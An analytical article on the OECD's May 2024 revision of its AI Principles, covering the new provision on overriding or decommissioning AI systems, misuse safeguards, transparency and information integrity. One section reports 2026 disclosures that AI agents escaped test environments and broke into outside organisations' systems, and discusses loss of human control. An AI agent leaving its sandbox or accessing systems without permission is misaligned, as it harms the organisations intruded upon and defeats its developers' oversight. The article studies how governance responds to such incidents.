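# The May 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles

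## What the OECD AI Principles are and who prepared the revision

The OECD AI Principles are ten short standards for artificial intelligence. Five concern how people and organisations should build, run and use AI systems, and five what governments should do. They form the core of the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. On 3 May 2024, ministers meeting in Paris under Japan's chairmanship adopted a revised text. They kept the ten Principles but reworded parts of them, partly to address generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

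The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that had 38 member countries in 2024, most of them high-income democracies. Its staff gather data and compare national policies, and its members use it to agree on common standards. Its highest body is the Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and a representative of the European Commission. The Council meets once a year at ministerial level, and it adopted both the 2019 Principles and the 2024 revision at these meetings.

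### What adherence commits a government to

The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which have no legal force. The notes attached to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe Recommendations as a political commitment and say that adhering governments are expected to "do their best" to carry them out. In keeping with that status, almost every provision says what someone "should" do, often with a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". There is no penalty, complaints procedure or inspection, and follow-up consists of a periodic report to the Council.

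In *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI website from 20 May 2024, Čorba, Iida and colleagues treated the Principles' lack of legal force as an advantage, because governments can fit them to national conditions at their own pace. They also called adoption "a strong commitment", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim, since a government that chooses how and when to comply can hardly be in breach.

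Countries outside the OECD may also adhere to the Recommendation. The implementation report, the OECD's five-year review of the Recommendation (OECD, 2024), lists eight that had done so by December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. With the 38 OECD members, that makes 46 adherents. The figure of 47 that Čorba and colleagues gave in May 2024 includes the European Union, which takes part in the OECD's work without being a member country. The implementation report lists the Union alongside the "46 Adherents" rather than among them. The official text does not list adherents, and it remains unclear whether any government has joined since December 2023.

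The ten Principles, under the headings they have had since May 2024 (that of 1.2 is shortened), are these:

| No. | Heading | Gist |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders should steer AI towards benefits for people and the planet |
| 1.2 | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, fairness and privacy | AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and provide for human oversight |
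| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | People should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its output |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work safely in normal use and under foreseeable misuse |
| 1.5 | Accountability | AI actors should answer for their systems, keep them traceable and manage risks |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Governments should consider long-term public investment, including in open tools and datasets |
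| 2.2 | Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Governments should widen access to data, computing power and AI knowledge |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI | Governments should allow controlled testing and make their rules work together across borders |
| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Governments should support training and help displaced workers |
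| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Governments should work together on technical standards and comparable measurements |

"AI actors" are the organisations and individuals that play an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those that deploy or operate it. "Stakeholders" is a wider term that includes anyone an AI system affects, even indirectly. The headings of 1.2, 2.2 and 2.3 date from 2024. Principle 1.2 was previously headed "Human-centred values and fairness".

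### From the expert group to the adopted text

The OECD began work on AI policy in 2016 with a forum on technology foresight. In May 2018 its Digital Policy Committee agreed to form an expert group to scope a set of principles. The committee, where national delegates deal with digital questions, was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the committee and the expert group.

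The group had over 50 members. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from member countries and staff of IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as trade unionists, privacy advocates and academics. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, also had people in the group. One subgroup worked on what AI is and another on the lifecycle of an AI system. The experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and then gave the committee a final paper, which it used to develop a draft Recommendation. The committee approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation.

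The committee then wanted to keep outside experts on hand, so in July 2019 it agreed to create an informal Network of Experts on AI. One group within the network studied national AI policies from February 2020. In early 2022, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for the network, the committee turned that group into an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance. Both later revisions were prepared through this Working Party.

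The OECD revised the definition of an "AI system" first. A small group of Working Party members discussed it at a workshop on 6 October 2023. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation whose representative had volunteered for the work, published a notice of the workshop, *Second informal workshop of AIGO small group* (2023). According to the notice, Audrey Plonk, who headed the OECD's division for digital economy policy, was to chair the session. The committee approved a draft on 16 October in a joint session with the Working Party, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

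Under the new definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD gives the purpose of five edits:

- The objectives of a system may be explicit or implicit, so a system can qualify even if nobody has spelled out its goals.
- The definition puts more weight on input, which may come from people or from machines.
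- "Content" now stands among the possible outputs, next to predictions, recommendations and decisions. This makes plain that the Recommendation applies to generative AI.
- "Physical" replaced "real" as the counterpart of "virtual", for clarity and to match other international texts.
- A reference to "adaptiveness after deployment" reflects the fact that some systems go on changing once they are in use.

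On 15 December 2023 the committee approved an explanatory memorandum to go with the definition's new wording. According to the OECD's implementation report, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use the updated definition. Although the Recommendation commits governments only politically, the AI Act is binding law, so the definition helps to decide which products fall under European regulation.

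The wider review was already due, because in 2019 the Council had told the committee to report on implementation within five years. In December 2023 the Working Party's delegates were sent a questionnaire on difficulties in applying the Principles, their continued relevance and how far governments had publicised them at home. Further questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI came from a questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments' 2023 initiative on advanced AI. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) records that the Working Party held its eighth session on 26 March 2024, in Paris and online.

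The implementation report, C/MIN(2024)17, followed on 24 April 2024. In it, the committee, working through the Working Party, concluded that the Recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall" but that there was an opportunity to update it. The summary lists updates on false information, misuse, transparency, harmful or undesired system behaviour, and responsible business conduct.

Much of the evidence for the first half of that verdict comes from a survey in which national contact points report their own policies twice a year. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the adherents and the European Union. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD compared these strategies with the Principles and found a good deal in common. This overlap is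 weak evidence of influence, because most AI strategies would include research funding and skills training even if the governments writing them had never read the Recommendation. The number of initiatives also doesn't measure what each one achieved.

The named cases are stronger evidence. Israel and the United Kingdom wrote cross-sectoral principles that reflect the OECD's, and Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on them. These cases show that officials use the text as a reference, which is roughly what the report claims, but not that AI systems in those countries became safer or fairer. Another limitation is that the committee judging the Recommendation had also proposed it.

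The Digital Policy Committee proposed the revision, and ministers adopted it on 3 May 2024, nine days after the date on the report. The OECD says the adopted text also refers explicitly to environmental sustainability and calls for jurisdictions to make their AI rules work together, changes that the report's summary does not list.

### The Working Party and its chairs

The Working Party and the 2018 expert group are different bodies, but they share the abbreviation AIGO, and the implementation report uses it for both within a few paragraphs. The expert group was informal and temporary, and was set up to scope one text. Its members included company staff, academics and campaigners. The Working Party is a permanent part of the OECD's committee structure. Member governments nominate its members, whom the OECD describes as "primarily national officials responsible for AI policies in their respective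 countries".

It directs the committee's work on AI. Its members review how countries design and evaluate their AI policies, look ahead to emerging technologies, and supervise the data work of the AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's public website on AI. The OECD describes the group's main priority as helping governments, including those of countries outside the organisation, to put the Principles into practice.

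Groups outside government participate through four recognised bodies. Business at OECD represents companies, the Trade Union Advisory Committee represents unions, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council represents civil society, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee represents engineers and standards bodies. All four take part in the Working Party, as does the European Commission, and all may nominate people to the informal Network of Experts. Pam Dixon, the executive director of the World Privacy Forum, for example, was an invited expert in the 2018 group, volunteered for the subgroup on the definition and attended the March 2024 session as a delegate. The network's experts are unpaid volunteers, and under the OECD's terms of reference they make no official decisions and issue no guidance in the organisation's name.

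Juraj Čorba may have chaired the Working Party while the revision took shape, between December 2023 and April 2024, but it is unclear when he took office. An undated OECD speaker page, *Juraj Čorba*, names him as chair and describes him as an expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's ministry for informatisation. An undated profile on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, also titled *Juraj Čorba*, lists him only as a member. The best clue to the starting date is in the December 2023 issue of *OECD v skratke* (2023), the bulletin of Slovakia's Permanent Mission to the OECD. In it, the Slovak ambassador, František Ružička, predicted that AI rules would be at the centre of OECD debate in 2024, then welcomed the news that Slovakia "will chair" the working party on AI.

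Slovakia had secured the chair before the end of 2023 but had not yet taken it up. Čorba may have taken over early enough in 2024 to preside over part of the drafting, but neither the date nor his predecessor's name is established. The OECD's *Andras Hlacs* credits András Hlács, a possible predecessor formerly of Hungary's delegation, with co-chairing the earlier informal group on national AI policies, which is a different post.

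It is also unclear whether Yoichi Iida of Japan already chaired the Digital Policy Committee when it sent the revision to ministers. He held the post by 25 June 2025, when Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* listed him as the committee's chair and a session moderator. He and Čorba wrote the May 2024 post on the update with two others, which suggests that both were close to the work. But the post does not identify who drafted what, and the official history of the revision names the committee and the Working Party but no individuals, so what either man contributed to the wording is unknown.

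### The next review

The official copy of the Recommendation stored in September 2026 shows no revision after that of 3 May 2024. The revised text requires the Digital Policy Committee, through the Working Party, to report again on implementation, dissemination and continued relevance within five years of the revision, by May 2029. After that, it must report at least once every ten years, so the following report could come as late as 2039. Any further change to the Principles would need a new decision by the Council. The Council can act before a report is due, as it did in November 2023 when it replaced the definition without waiting for the five-year report.

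## Safety, misuse and the means to override or shut down AI systems

Before May 2024, the OECD AI Principles had no provision on stopping an AI system that goes wrong. The closest text was a sentence in the definitions that allowed for a decision to retire a system at any point during its operation. The revision added a provision on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems to Principle 1.4, which covers robustness, security and safety. It also moved two older clauses, on traceability and risk management, from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5, on accountability. The table compares the earlier wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ministers adopted.

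| Subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe functioning | 1.4(a): no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions | 1.4(a): no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in the same conditions |
| Override and shutdown | None | 1.4(b): mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways |
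| Human control | 1.2(b): safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | 1.2(b): safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse |
| Accountability | 1.5: AI actors answer for the proper functioning of systems | 1.5(a): the same |
| Traceability | 1.4(b): records of datasets, processes and decisions | 1.5(b): the same |
| Risk management | 1.4(c): systematic, in every phase of the lifecycle | 1.5(c): the same, plus responsible business conduct and a longer list of risks |

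Another new clause, 1.4(c), concerns information integrity. Clause 1.4(a) changed only slightly. The 2019 version already called for secure systems but limited only their safety risks, and the revision extends that limit to security risks.

### How the override provision works

One of the two situations Principle 1.4(b) covers is a system that risks causing "undue harm". A risk is enough, so the mechanism to override or shut down the system has to exist before anyone gets hurt. "Undue" implies that some harm is tolerable (a self-driving car that brakes hard for a pedestrian may bruise its passenger), but the Recommendation contains no test for when harm becomes undue.

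The other situation is "undesired behaviour" by a system, which need not involve harm. It is unclear whose wishes count. A chatbot that steers customers towards expensive loans may be doing exactly what the bank wants, though no customer would want it. If only the operator's wishes count, the chatbot would fall under 1.4(b) only because of the harm it might do.

The provision lists three remedies. Overriding a system means setting aside its decision or taking over from it, as when a doctor rejects a computer's ranking of patients. Repairing a system means changing it, and decommissioning means retiring it. The list omits temporary suspension, which many operators would try first, although a generous reading of "override" would include it. The word "safely" matters because a sudden stop can itself do damage, for instance if the software is balancing a power grid. It follows "decommissioned",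 and it is grammatically unclear whether it also applies to overriding and repair.

Two qualifiers soften the provision. "As appropriate" limits the duty to have mechanisms. Some limit is sensible, since a spam filter hardly needs a shutdown procedure, but the provision gives no criteria for deciding what is appropriate. "As needed" concerns the use of the mechanisms. The provision omits the phrase "where technically feasible", which appears in 1.4(c). An operator who cannot shut a system down would therefore have to argue that a shutdown mechanism was inappropriate, which is harder than arguing that it was technically impossible.

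Principle 1.4(b) also calls only for the ability to shut a system down. A company that had a working off switch but declined to use it would still meet the literal wording, whether or not it met the other principles.

The provision does not name a responsible actor. The two clauses that moved to Principle 1.5 both began by assigning a duty to AI actors, and without them no sentence in Principle 1.4 names anyone. The Recommendation does call on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles, and 1.5(a) makes those actors accountable for respecting the principles, so the duty falls on someone in the system's lifecycle. But if one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third runs the product, the text does not specify which of them must have the means to override it or shut it down.

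It is also unclear whether a human has to do the overriding. In the background note that precedes the official text, the OECD describes the aim as safe override, repair or decommissioning "by human interaction". Principle 1.4(b) omits those words, so an automatic cut-off, or a second AI system that monitors the first, would satisfy it. The note is not enough to establish a human requirement, because the OECD warns that such material does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. Principle 1.2(b) is a better basis for a human role, because it calls for human oversight and, under the Recommendation, the principles should be considered as a whole.

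### Loss of control as the stated reason

In paragraph 51 of the implementation report, the OECD explained the provision's origin by linking it to discussions of the risk that humans lose control over AI systems. It called this risk a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and at the summits then planned in Korea and France.

The adopted text does not mention loss of control. Its wording is broad enough to cover both a faulty pricing tool and a system that nobody can stop. This may have made the provision easier to accept for governments that doubted the more extreme scenarios, though the OECD does not explain why it chose this wording.

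Paragraph 51 also lacks the words "as appropriate" and "safely". The paragraph describes a proposed change without quoting a draft, so the difference may be loose paraphrase, or negotiators may have added the words in the nine days between the report and the ministers' decision.

The idea is older than the summit. In October 2018 the Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, issued the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which include a "termination obligation" requiring an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it if human control is no longer possible. This is stricter than 1.4(b) because it names the responsible party and obliges it to act, although it applies only once control has been lost. Paragraph 51 cites the summit but not the Guidelines, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that the OECD's drafters borrowed from them.

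### Misuse and the duties of AI actors

The ability to shut down an AI system is of limited use against a person who misuses one that is working as designed. The revision addresses this problem mainly in Principle 1.2(b), under which AI actors should now have safeguards against risks from use outside a system's intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse. The OECD reasoned that people can repurpose adaptable systems for tasks their designers did not plan, that malicious users may exploit them for cyberattacks or disinformation, and that human error or technical failure can lead to unintentional misuse.

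Principle 1.4(a) already covered "foreseeable" misuse in the original text. Principle 1.2(b) goes further by placing the duty on AI actors and setting no foreseeability limit, although safeguards need only suit the context and the state of the art. Use outside a system's purpose can overlap with unintentional misuse, as when an office worker relies on a general chatbot for a drug dose. The overlap matters little because the duty is the same in each case.

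The revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" in the same clause. The OECD gave no reason for this. "Determination" suggests that a person makes the decision, whereas "oversight" suggests that a person watches and can step in. The newer phrase fits systems that take thousands of actions an hour, but it requires less human involvement in each action.

The OECD said it moved traceability and risk management to Principle 1.5 because both apply to all five values-based principles and to every phase of the lifecycle, not to safety alone. The revised definition of the lifecycle ends with a "retire/decommission" phase, so the duty to manage risks in each phase now extends to how a company takes a system out of service.

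Under Principle 1.5(c), AI actors should also adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for its voluntary standards on how companies should find and deal with harm connected to their business. Where appropriate, they should do this in co-operation with suppliers, users and others. The implementation report mentions hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. A company that only sells chips or lends money may not be an AI actor, and the principles reach it mainly through this clause.

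The revision also added labour rights and intellectual property rights to the list of risks, which in 2019 consisted of privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The OECD included intellectual property rights because concern about them had grown sharply with generative AI. It changed "bias" to "harmful bias", and gave as examples bias that leads to discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. This narrows the clause and leaves room for a company to argue that a skew in its system's results is harmless.

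### An agent that leaves its test environment

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that take a series of actions on their own to carry out tasks, had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office had requested information from both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, said that one OpenAI agent broke into another AI company and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations.

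The Recommendation would apply if an agent that a company was testing before release left the test environment and entered an outsider's system. Nobody would have bought or used the agent yet, but testing is one of the lifecycle phases.

One trigger in Principle 1.4(b) is undesired behaviour, and entering another organisation's system without permission qualifies on almost any reading. The exception might be a test of whether the agent would try to escape, in which the developer wanted to see the attempt. Even then, the intrusion would risk harming the other organisation. It is less clear whether that risk began with the escape or earlier, when the company gave a capable agent the access that made escape possible.

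Under Principle 1.4(b), the company should have been able to halt the agent, correct the fault and, if correction failed, withdraw the system. The provision does not set a response time, require shutdown rehearsals or specify whether the mechanism must also work outside the test environment. A control that stops the agent only on the company's own machines may not address its effects elsewhere.

Under Principle 1.5(a), the company is accountable because it built and tested the agent. An outside firm that ran the tests would also be an AI actor, and its share of responsibility would depend on its role. The principle does not specify whom they must answer to. In the implementation report, the OECD explained that accountability after a bad outcome implies acting to secure a better one in future. It did not mention compensation for the organisation whose system the agent entered.

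Under Principle 1.5(b), the company should have records that let others analyse what the agent did and help the company respond to inquiries. These would include human decisions, such as who approved the agent's network access. The principle does not define how complete the records must be or who is entitled to see them. This matters in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

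Under Principle 1.5(c), the company should have assessed the risk of escape before the test and should reassess it afterwards. Co-operation with "other stakeholders" could include warning the affected organisation, but the clause does not require the company to notify anyone and sets no deadline.

### Whether the wording is too vague to test

Principle 1.4(b) does not specify who may use a shutdown mechanism, what should prompt its use, how quickly it must work or whether it must be tested. A company could therefore claim to comply whether it has a tested cut-off or only the telephone number of an engineer.

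Some adherents had made a similar complaint about the older text, telling the OECD in the survey for the implementation report that they struggled to turn the values-based principles into practical measures. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective against risks from the most advanced systems. These answers predate the override provision, but the new wording is just as general.

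The usual defence of the principles' deliberate generality is that later guidance and law give them content. The Recommendation instructs the Digital Policy Committee to develop practical guidance. Since 2024 the OECD has produced two relevant documents, and the EU's AI Act contains binding rules on human oversight.

The first OECD document, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), reduces 88 possible items of information to 29, seven of them mandatory. It distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. Harm means injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

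This helps clarify what "harm" means in 1.4(b). The agent's escape would count as an incident if the agent damaged the outsider's property, and probably as a hazard if it did not. But the severity scale, which runs from hazard to disaster, has no threshold for "undue" harm, and the framework does not cover behaviour that is merely undesired. The system's degree of autonomy and the action taken to stop it are optional entries, so a complete report could omit a shutdown. Perset and colleagues also state that they offer no specific guidelines on preventive or corrective action.

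The second document is much closer to what an auditor would need. The OECD (2026) approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January 2026 to help companies apply both the AI Principles and the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational enterprises. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from the Australian government office that promotes those guidelines, reports that the guidance was released at that year's AI summit in India.

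Among the OECD's examples are mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. That is a workable definition of undesired behaviour. The guidance also describes a response plan to draw up before deployment, which should cover:

- the risk scenarios that call for correction, and the signs that a system is deviating from expected behaviour;
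- the members of the response team and the decisions each of them may take;
- which decisions are automated and which are left to people;
- how far the plan is binding.

Temporary suspension, missing from 1.4(b), also appears here, with a "high bar" for returning a system to service after it has proved capable of harm. The OECD also addresses when to stop a system. Where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, it considers it important to cease development and deployment until the company can manage the risk.

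The guidance is also clearer about who is responsible. A company that causes harm should stop and remedy it. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, and one linked to the harm only through a business partner should use its influence on that partner. In the example, the developer would owe the affected organisation a remedy, which Principle 1.5 does not mention.

The guidance still has gaps, since it sets no response times and ties the response plan to deployment, whereas the agent in the example escaped during testing. The OECD stresses that its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not suit every situation. OECD Watch, a civil society network, had campaigned for a stronger text. Its response, *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, criticises the guidance for failing to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI,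 but still calls it useful.

The guidance is voluntary, but it is linked to a complaints process. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises maintain National Contact Points, which hear complaints that a company has breached those guidelines, and the OECD expects these offices to draw on the AI guidance. Someone harmed by an AI system may therefore be able to complain under the enterprise guidelines, while the AI Recommendation has no complaints process of its own. A contact point cannot impose a fine or order a shutdown.

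The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is firmer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor could test much of this. But Article 14 is a poor example of a law spelling out the OECD's principle, because the Commission proposed the stop button in April 2021, three years before 1.4(b) existed. The table in the due diligence guidance that matches measures against harm to provisions of the AI Act also omits Article 14.

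Article 14 also covers only high-risk uses such as recruitment, so it would not normally apply to a general-purpose agent being tested in a laboratory. The obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so companies may not yet have to meet them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026.

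Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope, so it is uncertain whether those duties cover the escaped agents. The OECD's principles are not binding, but they clearly apply to testing. Stanciuc reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

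## False information, generative AI and the environment

The 2019 Principles did not mention false information, and the revision added two provisions on it. Principle 1.2(a), on human rights, now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" among the values that AI actors should respect. Under Principle 1.4(c), on safety, mechanisms should exist "where technically feasible" to strengthen information integrity. The implementation report links information integrity to people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and plural sources of information.

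The AI Recommendation defines none of these terms. The OECD supplied definitions seven months later in a separate standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024). Disinformation is verifiably false, manipulated or misleading content that someone knowingly creates or shares to deceive, manipulate or cause harm. Misinformation is verifiably false or misleading content that someone shares without knowing it is false or misleading and without meaning to deceive. A forged recording of a candidate is disinformation when the forger posts it and misinformation when a voter who believes it forwards it.

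### Why there are two provisions

In paragraph 41 of the implementation report, the OECD warned that increasingly realistic synthetic content could mislead people, perpetuate discrimination, distort public debate and markets, incite violence and threaten democratic processes. Most of these harms affect people's rights, which explains why the issue appears in Principle 1.2. Paragraph 50 repeats the concern and adds that AI systems should not make reliable sources of information harder to find. Engineers can help with this, for instance by attaching a record of origin to every image a system generates, so a clause on mechanisms fits among the safety provisions.

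The OECD did not explain why it needed both Principle 1.2(a) and Principle 1.4(c), and a company that labels its synthetic videos could cite either. Principle 1.2(a) places the duty on AI actors and has no feasibility limit. Principle 1.4(c), like the override provision, does not specify who is responsible, and it applies only where the technology allows. That limit is significant because cropping or re-recording a file can remove many of the marks that identify it as synthetic.

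"Amplified" is an odd choice of word. Read literally, it fits a recommendation system that spreads someone else's rumour better than it fits an image generator that produces a fake. Paragraph 41 mentions both the creation and the propagation of synthetic content, so the OECD probably intended the word to cover both.

The report's survey offers little support for either clause. According to the OECD, most adherents saw disinformation and cybersecurity threats as the main risks of advanced AI. But there were 46 adherents, and the note under the chart of risks gives only seven respondents, compared with seventeen for the matching question about opportunities. Unless the note is a mistake, "most adherents" means most of those seven.

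### The free-speech objection and the case for the wording

Under Principle 1.2(a), AI actors should address false information "while respecting freedom of expression" and other rights that applicable international law protects. Under Principle 1.4(c), mechanisms for information integrity should also ensure respect for freedom of expression, but no other right is mentioned. This omission could matter for privacy, since a record of a video's origin that identifies its maker might expose a dissident. The broader limit in 1.2(a) would still help the dissident, because the principles should be read together.

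The objection to the wording is that these limits do not settle who decides what is false. "Misinformation" includes mistaken claims repeated in good faith, which are an exercise of free speech. "Verifiably false" is a fairly strict test, but "misleading" depends on judgement, and "addressing" such content could mean labelling or deleting it. A cautious developer might train a chatbot to avoid disputed medical or political questions, and a government could cite an international standard when pressing a company to suppress criticism.

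The OECD conceded part of this in its December 2024 standard, whose preamble acknowledges that disinformation is difficult to define and that laws against legal but harmful content risk unduly limiting expression. Not all the criticism came from opponents of regulation. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Note on OECD Draft Recommendation on Information Integrity* (2024), a human rights organisation's response to the public consultation, recommended changes to bring the draft closer to international standards, particularly on freedom of expression.

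The main argument for the wording is that free expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information, as the OECD noted in paragraph 50. A voter who cannot tell real recordings from forged ones has lost some of that freedom, even without censorship. The Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD, 2025) made a related case for the later standard, calling it the first international soft law on information integrity and welcoming its attention to journalism. GFMD had also prepared a joint contribution with the Information and Democracy Forum, which 22 partner organisations signed. Media-support groups have an interest in the standard because it encourages governments to support news organisations, but that does not make the argument wrong.

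The objection is stronger against 1.2(a) than against 1.4(c), because addressing misinformation requires someone to judge what is true, while a tool can show where a picture came from without anyone judging its caption. The AI Recommendation would have been less open to this criticism if 1.2(a) had covered only deliberate deception, but it would then not have covered chatbots that invent legal precedents without anyone intending it.

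### What the 2024 standard on information integrity adds

The Council adopted the separate standard on 17 December 2024, on a proposal from the OECD's Public Governance Committee, which had consulted the Digital Policy Committee. It addresses governments rather than AI companies, but several of its measures give Principle 1.4(c) some content:

- Governments should help people judge the origin of AI-generated material, for example through tested labels, watermarks or digital fingerprints.
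- They should encourage or require online platforms to work with AI providers on authenticating such material, especially during elections, as far as this is technically feasible and appropriate.
- They should clarify officials' own responsibilities for marking AI-generated content that the government publishes.
- They should report publicly on their requests to platforms to block or remove content or users.

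The last measure responds directly to the fear of hidden censorship. But the standard also lists removing content and ranking it lower among the responses platforms could use against disinformation, so the OECD's added detail did not end the concern about free speech. The Public Governance Committee must update the Council on progress by 17 December 2026.

### Generative AI without the name

When ministers adopted the revision, the OECD (2024) presented it as a response to general-purpose and generative AI, but neither term appears in the operative text. The Recommendation covers generative systems because it has counted "content" as an AI output since November 2023, and because the wording of several other provisions now applies to them.

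One change was to the definition of an AI system's lifecycle. The earlier version included "model building", while the new one includes building models "and/or" adapting existing ones to specific tasks. Many companies use generative AI in the second way, taking a large model from a supplier and training it further on data such as insurance claims. Such a company is clearly an AI actor under the new text, though it would usually have been one under the old text too. The OECD described the simplified definition as substantively the same but clearer.

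Because the Recommendation does not name generative AI, it will not need another revision when the fashionable term changes. The drawback is that the same ten principles apply to the developer of the most capable model and the operator of a spam filter, and the text relies on the phrase "appropriate to the context" to distinguish between them. In the survey for the implementation report, adherents had suggested tailoring the Principles to different types of AI, but the revised text does not do this.

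The 2024 revision added privacy to the heading of Principle 1.2. The OECD explained that it had identified privacy infringement as one of the main risks of generative AI, and that mentioning privacy more prominently would match the priorities of the G7, the European Union and the OECD's own members. The body of the principle already covered privacy and data protection in 2019, so the new heading emphasises privacy without adding a duty.

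### What changed in the transparency principle

The edits to Principle 1.3 are more substantial. Both versions open with a general commitment to provide meaningful information, appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art, but they differ in what follows.

| Purpose | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Information on AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
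| Awareness | People should know when they interact with AI, including at work | The same |
| Understanding a result | Information that enables those affected to understand the "outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on data sources or input, factors, processes and/or logic, so that those affected can understand the "output" |
| Challenging a result | Those adversely affected should be able to challenge the "outcome", based on plain information about the factors and logic | Those adversely affected should have information that enables them to challenge the "output" |

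The changes in the first row are a clear gain. A company that sells a chatbot should now explain the chatbot's limitations as well as what it does, which matters because a chatbot can write a fluent answer that is factually wrong. The text now also covers data sources and explicitly applies to "content". Plain-language information, previously tied to challenges by people whom a system had harmed, should now help anyone affected understand a result.

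The qualifier "where feasible and useful" weakens this provision. Developers often cannot trace why a large model produced a particular sentence, so some allowance for feasibility was hard to avoid. "Useful" is harder to defend, because the clause does not specify who judges usefulness, and the company holding the information may see little use in sharing it. The "and/or" also lets a company describe its data sources and leave out the logic. It is also unclear whether "sources" means a list of training material. By comparison, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

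The loss is clearest for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant because its system scored her as a poor risk. Under the 2019 text, she should have received plain information on the factors and logic behind the result. Under the 2024 text, the plain-language clause applies only where feasible and useful, and the clause on challenges no longer describes the information she should get, so the bank might offer her a reference number and a complaints form instead.

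She now has to argue for what the older text spelled out, but she still has an argument. The clause on challenges has no feasibility qualifier of its own, and it requires information that actually enables a challenge. If she cannot contest the score without knowing what went into it, the bank should tell her.

The change from "outcome" to "output" may also narrow the clause. If an AI system scores a loan application and a human officer then refuses the loan, the output is the score, while the outcome could include the refusal. "Output" suits generative AI better, since a person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime wants to challenge the chatbot's words. The OECD said only that the principle could benefit from clarifications about the information AI actors should provide. It did not defend the qualifier or explain why it separated plain language from the right to challenge.

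Principle 1.3 also leaves a gap on synthetic media. It calls for making people aware of their interactions with AI systems, but someone who watches a forged video on a news site is not obviously interacting with the system that made it. The case for labelling the video then depends on the provisions about false information.

### A few words on the environment

Before 2024, Principle 1.1 already included "protecting natural environments" among the benefits that stakeholders should pursue through AI. The revision added "environmental sustainability" to the intended results, alongside inclusive growth, well-being and sustainable development. Under Principle 2.2, governments should now foster an AI ecosystem that is "sustainable" as well as inclusive, dynamic and interoperable. The principle also mentions computing infrastructure for the first time, so "sustainable" applies to data centres, among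 other things.

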